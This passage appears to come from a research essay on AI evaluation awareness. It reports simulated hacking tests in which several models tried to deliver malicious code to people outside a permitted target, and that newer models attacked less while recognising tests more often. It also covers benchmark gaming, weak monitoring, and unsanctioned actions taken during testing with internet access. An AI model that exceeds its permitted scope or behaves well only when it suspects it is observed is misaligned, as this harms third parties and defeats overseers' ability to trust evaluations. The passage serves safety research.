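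Several published tests contain parts of this design. Ackerman's game varied what a teammate had seen and compared moves with answers, but did not measure activations. Prakash and colleagues traced how a model handles ignorant characters, but only through its answers about stories. The experiment with contrasting documents changed what o3's grader wanted, not what the grader knew. Järviniemi and colleagues recorded action, reasoning and answers from the same starting point, but varied the model's own information about its target. None of these studies combines the three reviewers with all four measurements.

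### Why fewer attacks may not mean better conduct

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 new simulated scenarios to find out how common the behaviour was. Each scenario gave the model a hacking challenge with a permitted target and a history of failed attempts. The researchers recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the challenge and, if not, the main reason it gave.

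| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
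| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low attack rate can reflect a model's limited capability or a limit on its text rather than its inclinations. GPT-5.5 never attacked, but mostly because it expected the attack to be impractical, and a more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead. Opus 4.8 reached its text limit in 153 of 200 runs, so it may have run out of room before some attacks could develop.

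Results for the Claude models released after Mythos 5 are harder to interpret because these models attacked far less but also recognised the scenarios as alignment tests far more often. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, though it identified such a test in 45% of its answers to an open question about the exercise's purpose. Opus 5.5 was the only model that never continued the attack in the replay, and the researchers think this may be partly because it suspected a test. They conclude that they can't confidently attribute the newer models' lower attack rates to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed.

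A rough calculation shows how much recognition would have to explain. Suppose Mythos 5 recognised none of the scenarios, and its successor behaves just as badly whenever it thinks a situation is real but never attacks when it recognises a test. The share of scenarios that the successor must have recognised is then:

1 − (new attack rate / old attack rate)

For the fall from 60% to 0.3% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, this comes to 99.5%. So either Mythos 5.1 recognised almost every scenario, including many where it may not have said so, or something else about its behaviour improved. Near-total recognition is plausible, since GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated.

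eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that, in Anthropic's own simulations, the share of runs with severely harmful actions fell from roughly 80% for Mythos 5 to about 30% for Mythos 5.1. The whole fall could have happened because Mythos 5.1 recognized just 63% of those scenarios as tests and avoided harmful actions in them. The two sets of figures don't conflict, because they count different actions, but a rate that differs this much between simulations is a poor estimate of what a model will do in real use.

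A model may also behave well on a test for reasons other than recognizing the test or having better values. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks. A model trained on many similar scenarios might behave well in all of them without representing any as a test, and still misbehave in an unfamiliar job.

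Suspicion doesn't always make a model behave better, as the edits to QwQ-32B showed. Astra remarked on fabrication many times but still attacked in 32% of runs. If it attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt, the test overstates the danger.

Discarding bad behaviour because the model thought the situation was unreal would be a mistake, since models can think this about real situations too. Mythos 5 wrote that a situation involving a real maintainer was unreal. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that a model appeared to think it was in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, which was real work. They recommend treating misconduct in simulations as important evidence even when the model says it is in one.

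### How far the evidence can rule out misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relied partly on evidence of this kind. It argued that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, citing experience with earlier models, the training processes and the company's alignment assessment. It also listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than Anthropic believed.

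METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, reviewed this part of the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July, but mainly because of the limits of what the models could do, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They judged that Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

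How much a passed test should reassure us depends on how often a misaligned model would pass it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, that an aligned model always passes the tests, and that a misaligned one passes 80% of the time because it usually recognises them. A pass then lowers the chance of misalignment only to about 8%. If a misaligned model would pass just 5% of the time, a pass lowers it to about 0.6%. The misaligned model's pass rate is hard to know because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

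Reassurance based on models' limited abilities also weakens as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research.

The October review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access METR had for the November review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though METR says it didn't change any of its conclusions during the company's checks. The review is therefore better evidence of gaps in Anthropic's argument than of how the models would behave.

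### What the remedies cost

More realistic scenarios can help. Rewriting prompts to resemble real requests lowered measured awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, and UK AISI has built a tool for this purpose that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. But realistic wording can't hide the fact that a subject rarely comes up in ordinary use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview's private suspicions rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown or discovering unethical information, which are among the most important for safety. The three-reviewer test is less exposed to this problem because failed tests and busy reviewers are ordinary parts of programming.

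Realistic tests can also be dangerous. In the July tests, UK AISI deliberately gave models internet access and turned off some safety filters, and the models took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude was told during a partner's test that it was in a simulation without internet access, although a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for further cases. Simulating the internet avoids this danger but gives a capable model more inconsistencies to notice. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their main analysis of the replay because it suspected a simulation too often.

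Internal measurements can detect recognition that a model never writes down, but they are most useful when they suggest something researchers can check elsewhere. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had decided the user's first language was Russian. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. Researchers have no similar record to check for a model's belief about a reviewer. Comparing readings across the three reviewers would help, because a reading that doesn't change when the reviewer's knowledge changes can't be tracking what she knows.

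These measurements also require access that many outside testers lack. Järviniemi and colleagues had the models' full written reasoning and say they could not have understood the incident without it. But they relied heavily on that reasoning and on the models' answers, both of which are hard to verify. Developers could share probe readings without handing over a model, but outsiders would then have to trust the developer's probe.

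Steering is the most direct way to test whether a model uses a representation, but its results are also the easiest to misread. Steering a model away from "test" can also weaken its refusals, so bad behaviour under steering may not be what the model would do if it actually believed a situation was real. In the three-reviewer experiment, researchers who steer the agent from "outdated" towards "up to date" should therefore check that its general willingness to refuse stays the same and that random pushes of equal size have no effect. They would also have to repeat this for each model, since a direction found in one network may not mean anything in another.

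Evidence from real use avoids the question of whether a scenario is convincing. The Institute for Security and Technology wants oversight to rely more on gradual release, live monitoring and incident handling. Developers could also run a modest version of the reviewer experiment during real use, randomly choosing whether a reviewer will open the log and truthfully telling the agent which. But serious misconduct may be too rare for such trials to catch, and monitoring may find it only after it has begun. UK AISI discovered the July attacks when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems.
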